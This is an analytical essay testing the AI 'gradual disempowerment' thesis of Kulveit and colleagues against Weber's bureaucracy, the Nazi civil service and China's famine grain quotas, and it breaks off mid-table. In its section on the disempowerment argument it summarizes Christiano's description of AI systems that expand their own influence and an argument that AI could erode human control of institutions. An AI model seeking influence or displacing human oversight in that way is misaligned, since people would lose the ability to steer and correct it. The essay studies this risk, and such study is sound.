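# Bureaucratic rationalization as a precedent for gradual human disempowerment by AI

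## What Weber meant by rationalization and what the disempowerment claim says

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used the term "rationalization" for the spread of calculation, written rules and expert procedure through government, law, business and daily life. He thought it had made modern states and firms more capable than anything before them, but he feared it would leave the people inside them with little say over what that capability was for. Gradual disempowerment, a much newer idea from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), is the claim that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power.

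Both ideas describe how an institution can improve by its own measures, such as cases closed or profit booked, while serving people worse, even when nobody intends it. If that has happened before, the record of how it happened and how people stopped it is evidence about whether it could happen with AI.

### Formal and substantive rationality

Weber described the problem mainly by distinguishing formal from substantive rationality in *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1978), an unfinished work published after his death. Formal rationality is the degree to which calculation or general rules guide action, whatever its ends. Substantive rationality is the degree to which action achieves chosen values, such as health, justice or subsistence.

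Suppose a grain dealer in a bad year records every purchase, wage and sale, values his stock at the market price, and ends the year with balanced accounts and a profit. A household in the next street is going hungry, but it has no money to buy grain, so its hunger doesn't appear in his accounts. The dealer has made no mistake, and his business is exemplary by a formal standard, but it has failed by a substantive standard that treats feeding people as the purpose of a grain trade.

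The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who introduced Weber's economic writings to English readers in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), explained why the two standards diverge. Money lets a manager add up unlike things, such as a mill, a week's labour and a sack of flour. This kind of calculation is most developed in capital accounting, where a firm values everything it owns and owes in money and compares the totals from one period to the next. It works best when independent businesses compete, owners have secure control of premises, equipment and labour, and workplace discipline is steady. The prices that result from competition record the outcome of a contest, which doesn't mean that anyone's needs have been met. Production must also follow what economists call effective demand, meaning desire backed by money, which a hungry household may lack despite its need.

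Weber knew that calling the dealer's trade a failure is a value judgment. Accountants can agree on whether a book balances, but people disagree about whether adequate provision means equal shares, shares according to work, or shares according to rank. So anyone who says that a rule has displaced a purpose has to say whose purpose it was and how they know.

Weber used the same contrast for law and administration, where formal rationality means deciding cases by general rules and by facts that the rules define in advance. He did not think formal rationality would simply prevail. Parsons stressed that for Weber the spread of calculation offends people's moral sentiments and so provokes interference with the market. This interference may settle into a balance or build up until it changes the whole system. Bezes, Billows and colleagues argue, against a common cliché, that Weber saw rationalization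 as an endless repetition of fitting means to ends, with new forms of irrationality constantly appearing, rather than as progress toward a rational society. Weber's speeches sound much more fatalistic than these accounts of his view.

### Why bureaucracy spread

Weber used "bureaucracy" to mean administration by trained, salaried officials who have fixed duties, work in a hierarchy, keep written files and follow general rules. He did not mean it as an insult, and he applied it to banks and political parties as well as ministries. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe his account as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model against which real offices can be compared.

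In the pure model, each office has a fixed area of responsibility and only the powers that the rules give it. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a citizen can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials work from written files and keep their work separate from their home life and public money separate from their own. They have specialised training, work full time, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. A superior appoints them, usually for life, and they receive a salary and pension so that they don't have to use the office to make money, as medieval office-holders did. They are loyal to the purpose of the office rather than to a master.

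Weber compared this apparatus to a machine and other kinds of administration to handwork, because it was faster, more precise, more continuous and better informed. He was contrasting it with government by notables, such as the landlords of eastern Prussia or the English justices of the peace, who ran local affairs unpaid and in their spare time. For complicated work, he argued, paid officials often cost less than even unpaid gentlemen. Modern business also needed them, because a firm can plan only if it can predict what the authorities will do. Weber therefore stressed "calculable rules", applied without regard for persons. He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", that is, the more completely it removes love, hatred and every other feeling that cannot be calculated.

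Weber's account is only partly a complaint, since he also tied this impersonality to the demand for equality before the law and to the democratic horror of privilege. An applicant who once depended on the squire's goodwill could now point to a rule. The apparatus can also obstruct decisions suited to the individual case, as it did in much of the later trouble. Weber conceded this in parentheses but set it aside as beside his point.

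Weber's other large claim was that a fully established bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy. The population cannot replace the experts who run it, so chaos would follow if they stopped work. A single official cannot stop the apparatus either, being a small cog in it. Because officials' loyalty is impersonal, the bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control at the top, so an occupying enemy need only replace the leading officials.

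This account includes two dangers. A bureaucracy may drift from its purpose while nobody directs it, or it may respond perfectly to someone who directs it badly. Only the first closely resembles gradual disempowerment, although the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Weber's evidence was historical comparison and anecdote, such as the ministers who carried on unperturbed after Chancellor Bismarck had gone, and he did not measure bureaucracy's superiority or its permanence.

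### The casing and the living machine

Weber voiced his fear most openly in Vienna in 1909, at a meeting of the Verein für Sozialpolitik, an association of German scholars and officials concerned with social reform. Several speakers had praised state and municipal ownership. In his reply, translated as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, Weber agreed that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as bureaucracy, "this human machine". He said that if faultless technical administration were the only goal, one should do away with everything except the official hierarchy.

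But he did not think it was the only goal. He said that calculation was now used to measure each worker's performance, and that each man was becoming a little cog whose one preoccupation was to become a bigger cog. He compared the result to ancient Egypt, but more mechanized. He thought the development could not be changed, and asked instead what people could set against it to keep some part of humanity free from a "parceling-out of the soul". In another English version of the speech, *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909), he foresees a world of "order-seekers" who become nervous and cowardly when order wavers for a moment.

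Weber also complained, more concretely, that conditions were worst in the state-owned mines, because officials who quarrel with workers every day come to think like employers. He told the meeting that Germany's upright civil service had done less for the country abroad than the partly corrupt officials of France, America and England had done for theirs. That comparison assumes the goal is national power, which was Weber's own substantive value and one that few readers would now choose. But an honest and accurate administration can serve its country badly whichever value is used to judge it.

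Weber's best-known image comes from *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published in 1904 and 1905. He wrote that modern people are forced to work in a calling, as the Puritans had wanted to do. Religious discipline had helped to build an economic order that no longer depended on religion. One Puritan minister had wanted believers to wear their concern for worldly goods like a light cloak, but it had become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a steel-hard casing. Parsons translated this in 1930 as "iron cage", a phrase that is still widely used. Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, argues that the translation loses part of the meaning, because a cage confines people but leaves their powers as they were, whereas a shell suggests that capitalism has produced a new kind of being.

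Baehr's point matters for judging institutions, because people who have grown up inside a shell, unlike prisoners who can see their bars, may not want to leave it or may be unable to imagine leaving. The absence of protest is then poor evidence that an institution still serves them.

Near the end of the First World War, Weber returned to the image of the casing in *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918) and applied it to bureaucracy and the factory together. He called a lifeless machine "congealed spirit", meaning human thought fixed in metal, which gives the machine its power over the working day of those who tend it. He called bureaucratic organisation a living machine, whose thought is fixed in specialised training, divided responsibilities, regulations and ranks. He wrote that the two together were building the casing of a future serfdom.

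Quotations of this prophecy tend to omit Weber's condition. He wrote that people might have to submit if they came to care only about good administration and having officials provide for their needs. Bureaucracy meets those demands better than any other structure, so the people he feared for would have food, pensions and competent government, but no means of changing anything.

### What Weber thought might hold it in check

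One check on bureaucratic power was rivalry between bureaucracies. Large private firms were as bureaucratic as the state, but the two were separate and could act against each other. A worker in a private mine could look to the state for help against the company, but a worker in a Prussian state mine had nobody to look to, so Weber called workers in state mines less free. He argued that abolishing private capitalism would merge the two hierarchies into one.

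Another was leadership by people who are not officials in spirit. Weber thought leaders and officials bear different kinds of responsibility. An official who receives a wrong order should object, but if his superior insists, it is a point of honour to carry it out as if he believed in it. Weber thought a politician who behaved like that would deserve contempt. A politician must be able to tell his master, whether monarch or people, that he will resign unless he gets the instruction he wants. Weber saw the entrepreneur similarly, as someone who fights for power and answers personally for its use.

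Weber thought Germany should find such leaders in parliament. A monarch could not control the officials, since he lacked their expertise and learned what they were doing from other officials. A parliament that could only refuse money and complain would do little better, because ministers would give it as little information as possible. Weber wanted ministers to come from parliament or need its confidence, to account for their actions in ways that committees could verify, and to govern along lines that parliament had approved. Parliament would then have real power, which would attract able people to compete for it.

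None of these checks is independent of the bureaucracy it checks. Weber described how parties had become bureaucratic machines with paid staff, and he thought they had to in order to win. He hoped that several such machines would compete, each led by a few independent people. He also remarked, without developing the point much, that to last, any form of rule needs some inner assent from influential people among the ruled.

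### How a means becomes an end

Weber described the casing but said little about how a particular rule stops serving its purpose. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained this in a 1940 essay, "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", through goal displacement, the process by which a rule or measure adopted as a means becomes the end that people pursue. In Merton's account, an office that needs reliable staff sensibly trains them to follow the rules strictly and makes their careers depend on it. Over time they come to treat the rules as absolute, without considering what the rules were for. They then apply a rule even in a case its drafters didn't foresee, and the devotion that usually makes the office efficient makes it fail. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen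 had not met the requirement of five years' continuous residence for citizenship, because he had left the country to go to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

Goodhart's law, in its general form, is that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people are rewarded for it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the original remark in 1975 about money supply: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. To see why, suppose a score S is the sum of Q, the quality that matters, and G, everything else that moves the score, such as record-keeping or the choice of easy cases. While nobody has a stake in S, nobody works on G, and a higher score usually means higher quality. Once money or jobs depend on S, people will raise whichever part is easier to raise. If that is G, the score rises without any gain in quality, and if the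 work on G takes time away from Q, quality falls. The damage depends on how easy G is to raise and on whether anyone checks Q in another way. Unlike Merton's officials, who have lost sight of the purpose, people who work on G may know exactly what the purpose is and may even regret what they are doing.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this worry to machine learning in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He expected machine learning to make society better at getting what it can measure, and so to widen the gap between, for example, cutting reported crime and preventing crime. He called the possible result a slow-rolling catastrophe. The essay also described trained systems that develop "greedy" patterns, expand their own influence and may cause sudden breakdowns.

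*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) cites Christiano as a forerunner and makes a fuller case that does not assume AI systems seek power. The argument has six steps.

1. The large systems that people live in, chiefly the economy, culture and states, at present broadly produce what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
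3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of those supports weaken, and outcomes may drift from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power can buy policy, and policy can bring more economic power, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
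6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Explicit control means people deliberately steering an institution, for example by voting, buying, suing or legislating. Dependence on people is an institution's need for human labour, taxes, soldiers or consent, which is said to keep it aligned with human interests. Kulveit and colleagues think that dependence matters more than explicit control but gets less notice, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They point out that in the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. People produce for other people, who can pay because they work too. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a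 dictator needs policemen who will obey. Front-line officials also have street-level discretion, the room to bend or interpret a rule in a particular case, which brings some human judgment into even the harshest law.

The two supports are less separate than they look in the list. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Much the same is true of a tax revolt or a mutiny. Without that dependence, these forms of explicit control would stop working even if they remained lawful. Lawsuits and elections depend less directly on anyone's labour, though somebody still has to enforce the result.

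Weber mainly stressed the population's dependence on its officials, whereas Kulveit and colleagues stress the officials' dependence on the population. Both kinds of dependence existed in the states Weber knew, and together they produced a kind of bargain. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would free officials from their dependence on the population.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state behaves differently when it needs its people less, and cite as evidence "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and become more independent of their citizens. The example is suggestive, although political scientists still argue over how strong the effect is. The stable share of income going to labour is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the economy has relied on people but not whether that reliance made the economy serve them. The rest of the paper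 is reasoning about incentives. They argue that companies and governments that keep humans in charge will be slower and more expensive than those that do not, and so will be outcompeted. Critics reply that this leaves out how strongly people resist.

How bad the end state would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Output grows, crime may fall and public services may run better, but people have less say in important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant and productive than before but marginal within the states that surround them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land,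 energy and raw materials, or because producing what they need is no longer profitable. Both can happen because people who have lost their wages have little money to spend on what they need.

Relative disempowerment would be much harder to notice than the other kind. It is also closer to Weber's well-administered serfdom, which most people living under it might experience as good government.

### How a precedent can test the claim

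Kulveit and colleagues call for historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions. But they also say that in every past case, however terrible, institutions still relied on human beings, and that this reliance limited the harm. If so, no precedent can show what happens when the reliance ends, and historical analysis cannot test steps 3 and 6. Whether AI continues the trend Weber described or breaks with it is a separate dispute.

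Historical evidence can test the other steps. It can show whether institutions follow a bad measure when they are rewarded for it (step 4), and whether the damage spreads to other institutions or those institutions stop it (step 5). Most usefully, it can show what corrected the institutions that went wrong (step 2). If a harmful rule fell because staff refused to apply it, or because the state needed the goodwill of the people it hurt, that would support the claim that institutions are corrected because they depend on people. It would also be a reason to worry about machines replacing the staff. If a court judgment or a lost election ended the rule, the claim would be weaker, provided that courts and elections keep their force without that dependence. An institution may also sometimes correct itself because its own results are alarming, which would count against the claim even more.

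Notorious failures cannot show how often formal procedure goes wrong, because they are known only because something went wrong, and the many offices where rules brought fair treatment are less well documented. A fair test counts both the procedure's benefits and its harms, and asks the same four questions about every case.

*Did a formal rule, price or measure displace the purpose, and by how much?* The purpose has to be one that was stated at the time or that the people affected would recognise. The size matters because almost every rule misfires now and then. A good answer compares the measure with an independent record, such as reported harvests with recorded deaths. It also has to show that those in charge didn't want the result, because if they did, the rule was serving its purpose.

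Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be the main driver of disempowerment. Command and convenience work differently. If a change is ordered from above, others can remove the person who ordered it. An office under no pressure from rivals may also adopt a rule simply because it saves effort, and it could then easily drop the rule.

*Did people see it, and could they undo it?* People can see a failure without being able to undo it. Clerks, patients or villagers often know about one long before anyone with the power to act on it does, and sometimes those with the power know but prefer to go by the figures.

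*What did the restraint or reversal rest on, and would that survive if machines did the work?* The answer depends on details of staffing and law that general theories of bureaucracy leave out. A clerk can restrain an office by refusing to sign a false return only if the office needs a clerk's signature. A judge's order can bind a ministry whether people or software run it, as long as someone outside the ministry can find out what the software did and has standing to sue.

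## The German civil service from the Kaiser to 1945

Between 1918 and 1933 the German civil service worked for a monarchy, a republic and a dictatorship, often with the same staff. Weber was observing this civil service when he wrote that a bureaucracy will serve whoever gains control of it. The civil service later did much of the administrative work of the Holocaust, the Nazi murder of about six million Jews. Some sociologists regard that work as the worst product of formal rationality. Other scholars, including several historians of the German state, think almost the opposite, that the Nazis had to destroy formal rationality before they could carry out the Holocaust.

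### Rule by officials

Under the Empire the Kaiser usually chose his ministers from among career officials, and parliament could not remove them. Weber blamed this on Otto von Bismarck, chancellor until 1890. In a passage from 1917–18, reprinted in *Eugen Richter and Max Weber on Bismarck's Legacy*, he wrote that Bismarck could not tolerate independent-minded men and left behind a nation used to having others handle its politics. He feared that parliament had become a rubber stamp for the ruling bureaucracy.

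As Paul du Gay (2020) points out in *The Bureaucratic Vocation*, Weber, who came from a family of officials, said that Germany's officials had passed every test brilliantly on specialised tasks but had "failed utterly" on political questions. His complaint was that the administration was good but nobody competent directed it. It is hard to say how much damage that did, because nobody knows what a stronger parliament would have done, and the existing one voted for war credits in August 1914.

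When the monarchy fell in November 1918, the new government asked officials to stay at their posts. Most did, and officials trained under the Kaiser helped to set up a parliamentary democracy. The constitution of 1919 guaranteed their tenure and required them to serve the whole community rather than a party. Darren O'Byrne, in *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins*, finds much the same behaviour in 1933, when leading officials of the republic helped to set up a dictatorship.

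Many historians explain the officials' conduct in 1933 by their beliefs, since a conservative official might well want national renewal, and some shared the Nazis' antisemitism. O'Byrne accepts that there was plenty of sympathy with Hitler, but says it cannot explain why men of the same kind had also worked for Social Democrats. He instead uses organisational theory to argue that a ministry can survive a change of regime because its goals don't depend on its members' motives.

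But officials did not work for just anyone. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, took over the government quarter of Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. Senior officials in the ministries mostly declined to take his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the capital. Kapp gave up after four days. The strike probably did more to defeat him than the officials did, since some of them were waiting to see who would win. Still, this is the clearest case in these decades of people stopping a government by refusing to work for it. Kapp had no lawful title to office, so the officials could refuse him in keeping with their own code. They did not have that reason to refuse Hitler, whom the president appointed in January 1933.

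### The purge law and the men who stayed

The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, of 7 April 1933, weakened the institution it claimed to restore. In the English text published by the Virginia Holocaust Museum, the law begins by allowing the government to dismiss officials even where ordinary law gave no grounds for it. Another section forced out officials of "non-Aryan" descent, and an ordinance issued four days later classified anyone with one Jewish grandparent as non-Aryan. A further ordinance, in Axel Tschentscher's translation, confirmed that judges, schoolteachers and professors counted as civil servants.

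President Hindenburg objected to dismissing Jewish war veterans. In a reply reprinted by Facing History & Ourselves, Hitler promised to do justice to the president's "noble feelings" as far as possible. The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933) then exempted men who had fought at the front and, according to the University of Oregon's edition, those who had entered the service before the First World War. Hindenburg died in August 1934, and the government ended the exemptions the following year.

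Franz Schlegelberger, state secretary in the justice ministry, is the clearest example of how the remaining officials acted. O'Byrne reconstructs his case from cabinet minutes. On 7 March 1933, about a week after the Reichstag fire, Hitler told the cabinet that he wanted the arsonist, Marinus van der Lubbe, put to death. German law set only a prison sentence for arson, so Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, proposed a retroactive law. Schlegelberger protested that nobody may be given a penalty that was not in law at the time of the act. He said that only Russia, China and a few small Swiss cantons ignored that principle.

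On 24 March he presented the cabinet with his own staff's draft of the legal framework for the execution. The state executed van der Lubbe the following January.

Schlegelberger had followed Weber's rule that officials should object and then obey, and his objection lasted seventeen days. By then he and his colleagues had also begun to propose measures of their own. On 21 March he introduced a decree against discrediting the government, with penalties up to death, and another setting up special courts with simplified procedure. The republic had set a precedent by using similar courts against political violence. The decree described the new courts as temporary but set no closing date.

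### Bauman's argument

Zygmunt Bauman's *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) is the best-known attempt to draw a general lesson from this apparatus. Bauman argued that modern civilisation was a necessary but not sufficient condition for the Holocaust, and that nothing in the logic of efficient administration could have ruled it out. Sociologists had usually treated the Holocaust as a breakdown of civilisation, in which old hatreds escaped modern restraints.

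Bauman begins with Hitler's goal of a Germany free of Jews. Hitler did not say how to reach it, and officials treated it as a problem to solve. They first tried emigration, and Adolf Eichmann of the SS, the Nazi party's elite corps, made his name by speeding up the departure of Jews from Austria. Conquest then brought far more Jews under German rule. A plan for a reservation around Nisko in Poland failed because the German administrators there did not want more Jews to police. Eichmann spent a year on a scheme to ship Jews to Madagascar, but the island was too far away and the British navy stood in the way. Bauman thinks that by October 1941 officials saw killing as the most feasible means, and that they chose it through their usual routine of comparing means and costs.

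Bauman then asks how thousands of ordinary people could take part. The historian Raul Hilberg had observed that most of them never fired a shot. They wrote memoranda, drew blueprints, telephoned and went to meetings. When a task is divided into many small steps, no single step looks like murder, and the person doing it has little reason to think about the final result. Bauman compares them to workers in an arms factory who welcome a big order while sincerely lamenting a war in Africa.

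Distance also makes killing easier, because people find it hard to hurt someone they can see. Men who shot their victims at the edge of a pit saw the deaths they caused. Their superiors, worried about morale as well as speed, switched to gas vans and then to gas chambers, where a man emptied a tin of pellets through an opening in the roof and did not have to look inside.

Technical duty also replaced moral duty. Bauman quotes the rule about the official's honour that Schlegelberger followed, and reads it as the mechanism of the crime. If each superior takes responsibility for his subordinates' actions, everyone can leave moral questions to his own superior. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded a mobile killing unit, told the court at Nuremberg that he had been a cog in a great machine and had surrendered his conscience to that fact.

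Officials defined the victims as outsiders to whom no one owed anything, starting with the word "non-Aryan" in a civil service regulation. The SS also exploited the victims' own good sense. A ghetto council that shared out rations fairly, or gave up some people in the hope of saving the rest, chose reasonably among options that the SS had designed.

### Where the argument fits badly

Killers shot about two million of the Holocaust's victims, mostly at close range and near the victims' homes. The large-scale shootings in the Soviet Union began in the summer of 1941, before the gas chambers existed. Distance cannot explain how these killers were able to do it. The sociologist Larry Ray notes that extensive research since Bauman wrote casts doubt on whether the Holocaust was essentially a calculated, bureaucratic process. Yaki Menschenfreund's *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity* (2010)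 objects more broadly to radical thinkers who present the Holocaust as a by-product of Western reason.

Bauman's claim that the killing never came into conflict with rational principles is also hard to reconcile with the correspondence of the time. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German commissioner for the Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked Berlin whether he should kill all the Jews regardless of the army's need for skilled workers in its arms plants. The ministry for the occupied eastern territories answered in December that economic considerations should in principle play no part, so it was not weighing the killing against the needs of the war economy.

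Bauman could reply that once killing was the goal, ignoring the labour shortage was an efficient way to pursue it. That is fair, but it greatly narrows his thesis, because almost any organised activity is rational in that sense, and most of the explanation then lies with whoever set the goal.

He also says goal displacement played a part. Specialists in Jewish affairs went on inventing petty bans after the deportations had begun, and in 1942 they forbade German Jews to keep pets. Nobody at the top needed to ask for this, because producing such rules was the specialists' job. This looks like Merton's process, though it matters little beside the killing, which the leadership wanted. The German bureaucracy was mostly serving bad leaders rather than drifting from their aims, so it is a loose parallel to gradual disempowerment.

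### Two states and many agencies

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer whose war service allowed him to keep practising in Berlin until 1938, saw the legal side of this from inside and secretly wrote a first draft of a book about it. *The Dual State* (Fraenkel, 1941) describes two systems operating at once. In the "normative state", officials and judges generally respected the law, and businesses could rely on contracts and property rights. In the "prerogative state", the political police and the party acted without legal limits. Fraenkel was struck by how cynically the authorities ignored the law across whole areas of life while applying the same provisions elsewhere with bureaucratic exactness.

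The prerogative state decided where its own jurisdiction ended, so anyone's legal protection lasted only until the police or the party declared a matter political. *Fraenkel's Dual State*, an article on labour law under the dictatorship, traces how that boundary moved. Law gradually changed from a limit on power into a tool of it, and government agencies came to steer the courts that had once supervised them. Fraenkel's evidence stops before the war and relies heavily on published judgments, which he knew were a poor guide to the political courts. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that a state can keep calculable rules for commerce after abandoning them for people.

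The top of the government was even less orderly. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) argues that the regime's growing violence had much to do with the collapse of rational structures of rule. Hitler hated chairing the cabinet, which had stopped meeting by early 1938. He disliked reading files and sometimes decided important matters without seeing them. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, wrote to an adjutant begging for an appointment because urgent business had been piling up since 4 September. When Hitler did write a major policy paper, in 1936, he gave copies to two men but not to his economics minister. He also undercut Frick's attempts to unify the administration.

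The Nazi state was very far from Weber's model. Party offices, ministries and SS departments had overlapping powers and no settled way to resolve disputes. Each tried to outdo the others, and the harsher proposal tended to win, a process the historian Hans Mommsen called "cumulative radicalisation". According to Kershaw, they took their direction from what they thought Hitler wanted. In February 1934, as Neal Ascherson recounts in *Hopping in His Matchbox*, a state secretary named Werner Willikens told agriculture officials that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve, so each of them had a duty to "work towards" him.

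This part of the German record is the closest to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition drove the agencies further than any single order did. Unlike in that mechanism, however, the agencies were competing for one man's favour. They tried to guess Hitler's wishes because rewards depended on serving his aims, and the process ended when he was defeated.

Eichmann fits Bauman's picture less well than he once seemed to. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 he presented himself as a man who had followed orders and arranged transport, and Hannah Arendt's report on the trial made him the model of the thoughtless functionary. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on papers and recordings from Argentina, where he talked at length to fellow Nazis in the 1950s. He told them he was both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical fighter for his own people,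 and said he regretted not having killed all the Jews on his list. He may have been showing off to that audience, just as he was pleading for his life before the court. But his conduct in Hungary suggests that he believed in the work, because in late 1944 he was still pushing to deport Jews when his superior, Heinrich Himmler, was ready to stop.

### What the rule-bound official can and cannot do

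Du Gay, following Weber, argues that setting aside one's own enthusiasms, declaring one's interests and treating like cases alike are a moral achievement that takes training. Without these practices, nobody could expect fair treatment from an official who disliked them. Du Gay therefore rejects the view of critics such as Bauman that the impersonal official lacks a conscience.

The Nazis seem to have agreed that this official was an obstacle. Jane Caplan's history of the administration in these years, which du Gay draws on, describes a continuous assault on its staff and procedures. In Oldenburg, where the party took power after the elections of May 1932, it froze most appointments, forced some officials to retire and replaced them with its own members. After 1933 such violations of procedure dismayed many officials, whatever their politics. Nazi doctrine held that an official owed his leader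 the personal loyalty of a Germanic vassal, which Weber said modern office had replaced.

This is a good but incomplete answer to Bauman. It explains Schlegelberger less well, who came from the old service, knew the rule at stake and defended it aloud before he helped destroy it. An ethic of objecting and then obeying protects people only while someone higher up respects limits.

"Formal rationality" covers both restraints, such as fixed laws, secure tenure and a right of appeal to an independent court, and capacities, such as files, registers, timetables, accounts and disciplined staff. The Nazis kept the capacities but, as du Gay argues, destroyed the restraints wherever they stood in the way. They chose their victims on the basis of a substantive ideology, which caused most of the harm, but Bauman is right that they could not have found and moved so many people across a continent without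 the registers and the railways.

The case of Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, shows what the restraints could still do. Kreyssig supervised the guardianship of people with mental disabilities, and in 1940 he noticed from his files that an unusual number of them were dying after transfer to other institutions. He concluded that the state was murdering them, forbade hospitals to move his wards without his consent, and filed a criminal complaint against the head of Hitler's private chancellery. The justice minister told him that a man who could not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge. The ministry retired him with his pension, and the killings continued.

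### The offer at Józefów

The most detailed evidence about refusal comes from policemen. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, most from Hamburg and many middle-aged and working-class. He used West German prosecutors' interrogations of 210 of them from the 1960s.

On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów. Visibly upset, he told them to pick out the Jewish men who were fit for work and shoot everyone else, including the children. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. The battalion shot roughly 1,500 people that day. As the shooting went on, more men asked their sergeants for other duties, hid in the village or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned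 to the firing squads got out of it in some way.

Very little happened to the men who refused. When the first man stepped forward, his captain was furious, but Trapp protected him. Comrades called the refusers weaklings, and some were later given unpleasant duties. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who had refused in advance, escorted the selected workers to a camp instead and later got a transfer back to Hamburg. Browning writes that in decades of post-war trials, no defence lawyer produced a documented case of a man who was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

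Browning's main explanation for why most of the men shot is conformity. The shooting would go ahead anyway, so a man who stepped out left it to his comrades. Those who refused usually said they were too weak, which avoided reproaching the others. Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), but concluded from Trapp's offer that the men killed because they thought it right, having grown up in a culture that had long wanted the Jews gone. He cited needless cruelty and souvenir photographs, and would not accept the men's later denials without other evidence.

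Browning replied that a few of the policemen came from Luxembourg and seem to have behaved much like the rest, as did many of the auxiliaries the Germans recruited in eastern Europe. A purely German hatred cannot explain their behavior. However, the Luxembourgers were very few, and the interrogations contain little about them. Goldhagen's caution about the testimony is also reasonable, since every man was talking to a prosecutor. The estimate of refusals has the same weakness, because a policeman questioned in the 1960s had a strong motive to say that he had missed.

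If the estimate is roughly right, men could refuse with little harm to themselves, but their refusal saved almost nobody. The battalion could still finish the shooting by evening without a fifth of its shooters. By the end of 1943, its men had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Kreyssig's refusal was limited in the same way, since the ministry could find another judge. The officials of 1920 were much harder to replace, because so many of them refused at once and a general strike was under way.

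The men's reluctance did cause problems for the regime, which changed its methods in response. At the battalion's next large massacre, at Łomazy in August, auxiliaries from a training camp did most of the shooting. After that the policemen's main task was to clear ghettos and load trains. Far fewer men tried to avoid these duties, and the new division of labour mattered more than Trapp's offer of a way out had. Bauman's point about distance explains well how the organisers kept their staff working once somebody had decided on the killing. Kulveit and colleagues count a dictator's need for obedient policemen as a restraint, but Hitler had more than enough of them in Poland in 1942, so machines would have removed a restraint that was already weak.

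## Grain quotas in China's famine of 1959 to 1961

In the 1950s about four-fifths of China's people worked in agriculture, and the Communist state relied on their grain to feed its cities and help pay for imported machinery. Between 1959 and 1961 more of them starved than in any other famine on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. The Carnegie Council's *The Other China* gives the official figure as 15 million. The totals differ so much partly because researchers have to work from incomplete records and subtract the deaths they would expect in ordinary years.

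The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to overtake Britain's economy within fifteen years. Nearly all the dead were villagers, and many lived in the places that grew the most grain.

### How the state set the quotas

In 1953 the government closed the private grain markets and became the only lawful buyer and seller. Peasants kept grain for food, seed and fodder and had to sell the rest to the state at the state's price. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), officials sent the purchased grain to cities, to provinces that grew too little, and abroad, and sold some back to villages that had a bad harvest or grew other crops.

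Planners set each area's quota at the start of the year by taking its past harvests and subtracting what its people needed for food and seed. Areas with better land therefore gave up a larger share of their crop. Leaders in Beijing divided the national target among the provinces, provincial leaders divided their shares among prefectures, and prefectural leaders divided theirs among counties. Officials collected the grain after the autumn harvest.

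Planners usually set grain quotas from harvest figures at least two years old, because inspectors often needed more than a year to verify a harvest. A committee of about seven men made nearly every procurement decision, and a message could take weeks to reach an outlying collective farm.

Fixing quotas in advance had the advantage that villages could not lower them by hiding grain. Peasants and village leaders knew how much they had harvested and Beijing did not, so quotas based on reported harvests would have rewarded villages for hiding grain, which many already did. But under a fixed quota, collectors take the same amount after a bad harvest.

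Suppose two regions each have 100 people and need 100 units of grain. In a normal year the first harvests 200 units and the second 120, so the state takes the surplus of 100 units from the first and 20 from the second. Then both harvests fall by 30 per cent.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Grain needed | 100 | 100 |
| Normal harvest | 200 | 120 |
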